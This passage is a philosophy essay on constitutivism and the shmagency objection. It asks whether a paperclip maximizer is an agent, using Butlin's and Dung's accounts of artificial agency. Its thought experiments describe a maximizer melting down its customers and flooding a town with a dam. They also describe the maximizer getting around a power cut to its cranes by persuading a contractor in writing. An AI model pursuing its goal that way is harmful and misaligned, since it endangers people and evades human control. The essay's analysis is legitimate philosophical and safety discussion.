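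Ferrero also doubts that a being with no regard for the standards of agency would live much as agents do, except by coincidence. But a paperclip maximizer could resemble us because it uses the same means, even if it had none of the deeper aims that constitutivists attribute to us. Anything that plans well for a distant goal will buy materials, keep useful appointments and prepare for bad weather, and much of human life consists of such things. Ferrero's best response would be that such a machine is an agent. He says that a shmagent who rejects only a particular aim, such as self-constitution, is proposing a rival account of what agency is. But if the maximizer's way of acting is enough for agency, constitutivists can't assume that agency includes anything more.

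### Inescapability and authority

Even if nobody can escape the standards of agency, it isn't obvious why that would give those standards authority. Being unable to stop checking that his front door is locked doesn't give a man a reason to check it again.

The paperclip goal has the two features Ferrero finds in agency, at least for the maximizer. It covers everything the machine does, and it is closed, because the machine always assesses the goal by counting clips. If these features were enough to give a standard authority, the paperclip goal would have authority over the maximizer.

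A constitutivist could reply that everyone who deliberates is stuck with agency, whereas only the maximizer is stuck with paperclips. But if paperclip maximizers were the only deliberators left in the universe, paperclips wouldn't become any more worth making. Ferrero could say that agency is closed because agents ask for reasons and give them, which is different from having one goal that governs every calculation. That may be right, but it suggests that the authority comes from something about reasons, not from our inability to escape them. Silverstein (2015) argues in *The Shmagency Question* that philosophers on both sides of the debate have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from, and have therefore greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection.

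### Doing without a reason to be an agent

A constitutivist can also deny that anyone needs a reason to be an agent. Facts about agency might give agents reasons to do things even if none of those facts is itself a reason and there is no further reason to be an agent, just as molecules can make a floor wet although no single molecule is wet. Constitutivists would still have to explain why the standards of agency create reasons and those of chess don't, but they had to explain that before Enoch's objection.

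This reply seems better than the appeal to inescapability, because it doesn't depend on who can ask the question. But it doesn't help much with the maximizer, because it concerns what follows from having the aim that makes something an agent, and the maximizer may not have that aim. If having an aim gives one reasons to pursue it, as Katsafanas's Success premise implies, then a machine with Velleman's drive toward self-understanding would have a reason to do what made sense to it. The maximizer, whose only final aim is to make paperclips, would have a reason to make them.

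### What minimal agency requires

Some recent accounts of artificial agency require much less of an agent than Korsgaard or Velleman do. Their purpose is to identify which AI systems are agents, not to derive morality from agency.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a program might learn to predict steel prices by comparing its guesses with past records. In reinforcement learning, a program might run a warehouse and receive a reward based on how well the warehouse does over a year. It could learn to buy steel before the price rises, even though this leaves it short of cash for a month. Butlin argues that, of the two methods, only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it makes systems sensitive to the instrumental value of what they do. The maximizer has this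 sensitivity, since it values steel only for the clips it will make later.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model what would result from one's actions. The maximizer does this whenever it assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action it could take, including those it won't.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) thinks no single property is enough to characterize agency and describes systems along five dimensions. The maximizer does well on at least four of them.

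| Dimension | Low level | High level | The maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Assuming a goal helps us predict what the system does | The system chooses by calculating the expected value of outcomes | High |
| Autonomy | It can start acting without a prompt | It relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge | High, though its final goal is built in |
| Efficacy | It controls its surroundings under human supervision, or controls only a virtual world | It acts on the physical world without help | High, once it runs its own factories |
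| Planning | It has learned that some things are useful for getting others | It makes coherent plans over long periods | High |

The lowest levels are very easy to reach. Bacteria count as goal-directed because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. According to Dung, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has little efficacy but scores high on everything else.

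The fifth dimension is intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then revise or endorse them accordingly. He assumes the system needn't be conscious. The maximizer has beliefs, or states that function like them. It can also recognize that a car's steel is a reason to melt the car, and change its mind if the steel turns out to be too brittle for clips. But it can't reject paperclips as a source of reasons. If reflecting on means is enough, the maximizer is an intentional agent. If reflection has to extend to final goals, it doesn't meet Dung's condition, but it might still be an intentional agent, because he leaves open whether there are other ways to be one.

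Butlin's standard is less demanding here too. Dung reports Butlin's argument that a reinforcement learner acts for reasons if it has a model of its environment and uses the model to choose between actions. Such a system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. The maximizer does this without having to reflect.

### The dilemma for every standard

The maximizer will meet any standard of agency weak enough for everything that plans and acts to meet. If a constitutivist strengthens the standard enough to exclude the maximizer, it may no longer apply to every agent.

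The maximizer understands itself but doesn't value that understanding for its own sake. It also prefers to keep its goal but doesn't judge the goal worthy. A constitutivist could require either missing attitude for agency, but a cat presumably has neither and still appears to act when it hunts a mouse.

One could define "agent" so that only beings with such attitudes count. That makes Enoch's objection harder to answer, because the maximizer would then be a real example of the capable non-agent he imagines. The replies to Enoch are most convincing when the standard is weak, such as the requirement to take effective means to one's goals. It is hard to see how a planner could dismiss that requirement and still be a planner. But the maximizer already meets it, so it does not need to dismiss it.

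Leffler tries to derive morality from only a few assumptions about agents. On his view, agents have beliefs and desires, and they are irrational if they don't want what they believe to be the best means to what they desire. He then argues that people's reasons depend on what idealized versions of them would desire, and that these include reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents so that each can satisfy their desires.

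The maximizer easily meets the requirement to want the best means to its ends. It is harder to show that it has a reason to cooperate with people it no longer needs and whose bodies and houses contain metal it could use. If an idealized maximizer would still want only paperclips, it is hard to see where that reason would come from. If idealizing the machine gives it a new desire to cooperate, then the conclusion depends on more than the weak starting point, and someone has to explain why the change idealizes the machine rather than replacing it.

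### Bad houses and bad agents

The best constitutivist answer to the dilemma is that a thing can be subject to a standard without meeting it, as a house that lets in the rain is still a house. Similarly, the requirements for being an agent can be easy to meet even if being a good agent is difficult, so the maximizer could be an agent by Butlin's test and a bad agent by Korsgaard's or Velleman's.

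This answer works only if something connects the two. With houses, the connection is that people build them for shelter. If we judge the maximizer by what its makers built it to do, which was to make paperclips, it is a superb machine. (The company might protest that it wanted clips to sell and that the machine has melted down its customers. But that makes the maximizer a bad product, which is different from being a bad agent.)

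A constitutivist can look for the connection in what the agent itself is doing, as with a chess player who aims at checkmate and plays badly. Ferrero allows for agents who give in to temptation or resent the demands of rationality, and he thinks constitutivists can argue even with massively defective agents. But he also says that someone who systematically fails to follow the standards of chess isn't a chess player. There must be a similar limit for houses, since a house with a hole in its roof is a bad house, but a solid block of concrete of the same size isn't a house at all.

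The maximizer's failures are systematic rather than lapses from its usual practice. A man who ignores the evidence about his own singing voice is a defective believer because his other beliefs mostly respond to evidence. The maximizer, by contrast, never rejects a final goal as unworthy.

The constitutivist's most promising argument starts from the maximizer's skill at assessing its plans, which it does constantly, dropping the bad ones. If assessing means and assessing ends are parts of a single activity, the maximizer does only half of it, and we could fairly call it defective, like a doctor who makes excellent diagnoses but never treats anybody. But they may be separate activities, in which case the maximizer is no more defective for failing to assess its ends than an adding machine is for failing to multiply. The constitutivist would have to explain why anyone who assesses means is committed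 to assessing ends too, and the maximizer looks like a clear case of something that does the first without the second.

Calling the maximizer a defective agent would also create a problem for constitutivists. According to Samuel, Kantians such as Korsgaard want to explain how moral facts move us. They object that realism seems to allow for reasons that leave the agents they bind completely unmoved. If the maximizer is subject to a standard that nothing in it responds to, constitutivists have to allow for such reasons too. They could accept this, but they would lose much of their view's supposed advantage over realism.

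### A dam above a town

Whether the maximizer is an agent is a separate question from whether anyone can criticize it, and from whether it could exist and be dangerous. Suppose a maximizer needs electricity and is damming a river, and the reservoir will cover a town. Even if the machine isn't an agent, because it doesn't aim to understand itself, the town is in the same danger.

The town now has 23 days left. The forecast was based on the rainfall, the supply of concrete and the machine's skill at planning. The philosopher's report hasn't changed any of these or shown that such a machine is impossible. It has only settled what to call the machine upstream. Müller and Cannon's doubts about existential risk, by contrast, do bear on what kinds of machine could exist, because they concern what a general intelligence could think.

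The residents can also still criticize the maximizer. An engineer might point out that a smaller dam would produce the same power with half the concrete, and the maximizer would act on that criticism. Someone else might say that flooding a town for paperclips is monstrous. A moral realist who said this could mean that the goal is objectively bad, while Street could mean that it is terrible by the values she and the residents share. Neither has to assume that the machine is an agent, just as people don't have to assume that a law is an agent to call it unjust. The residents can also blame the company that built the machine. If the philosopher is right, they can't say that the maximizer is bad *as an agent*, and there may be no point in resenting it.

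Suppose the council asks for a second opinion, and another philosopher applies Dung's account and finds that the machine is an agent to a very high degree. The water will still arrive on the same day, but his report may be more useful than the first, because goal-directedness, planning and efficacy all affect what the machine can do. The council might, for example, reduce the machine's efficacy by cutting the power to its cranes.

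Low efficacy wouldn't guarantee safety. By Dung's definition, a system that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because people have to act on what it writes. A maximizer with no cranes could still persuade a contractor in writing to finish the dam. Things with hardly any agency can also be deadly. Smallpox, for example, killed hundreds of millions of people without being able to plan.
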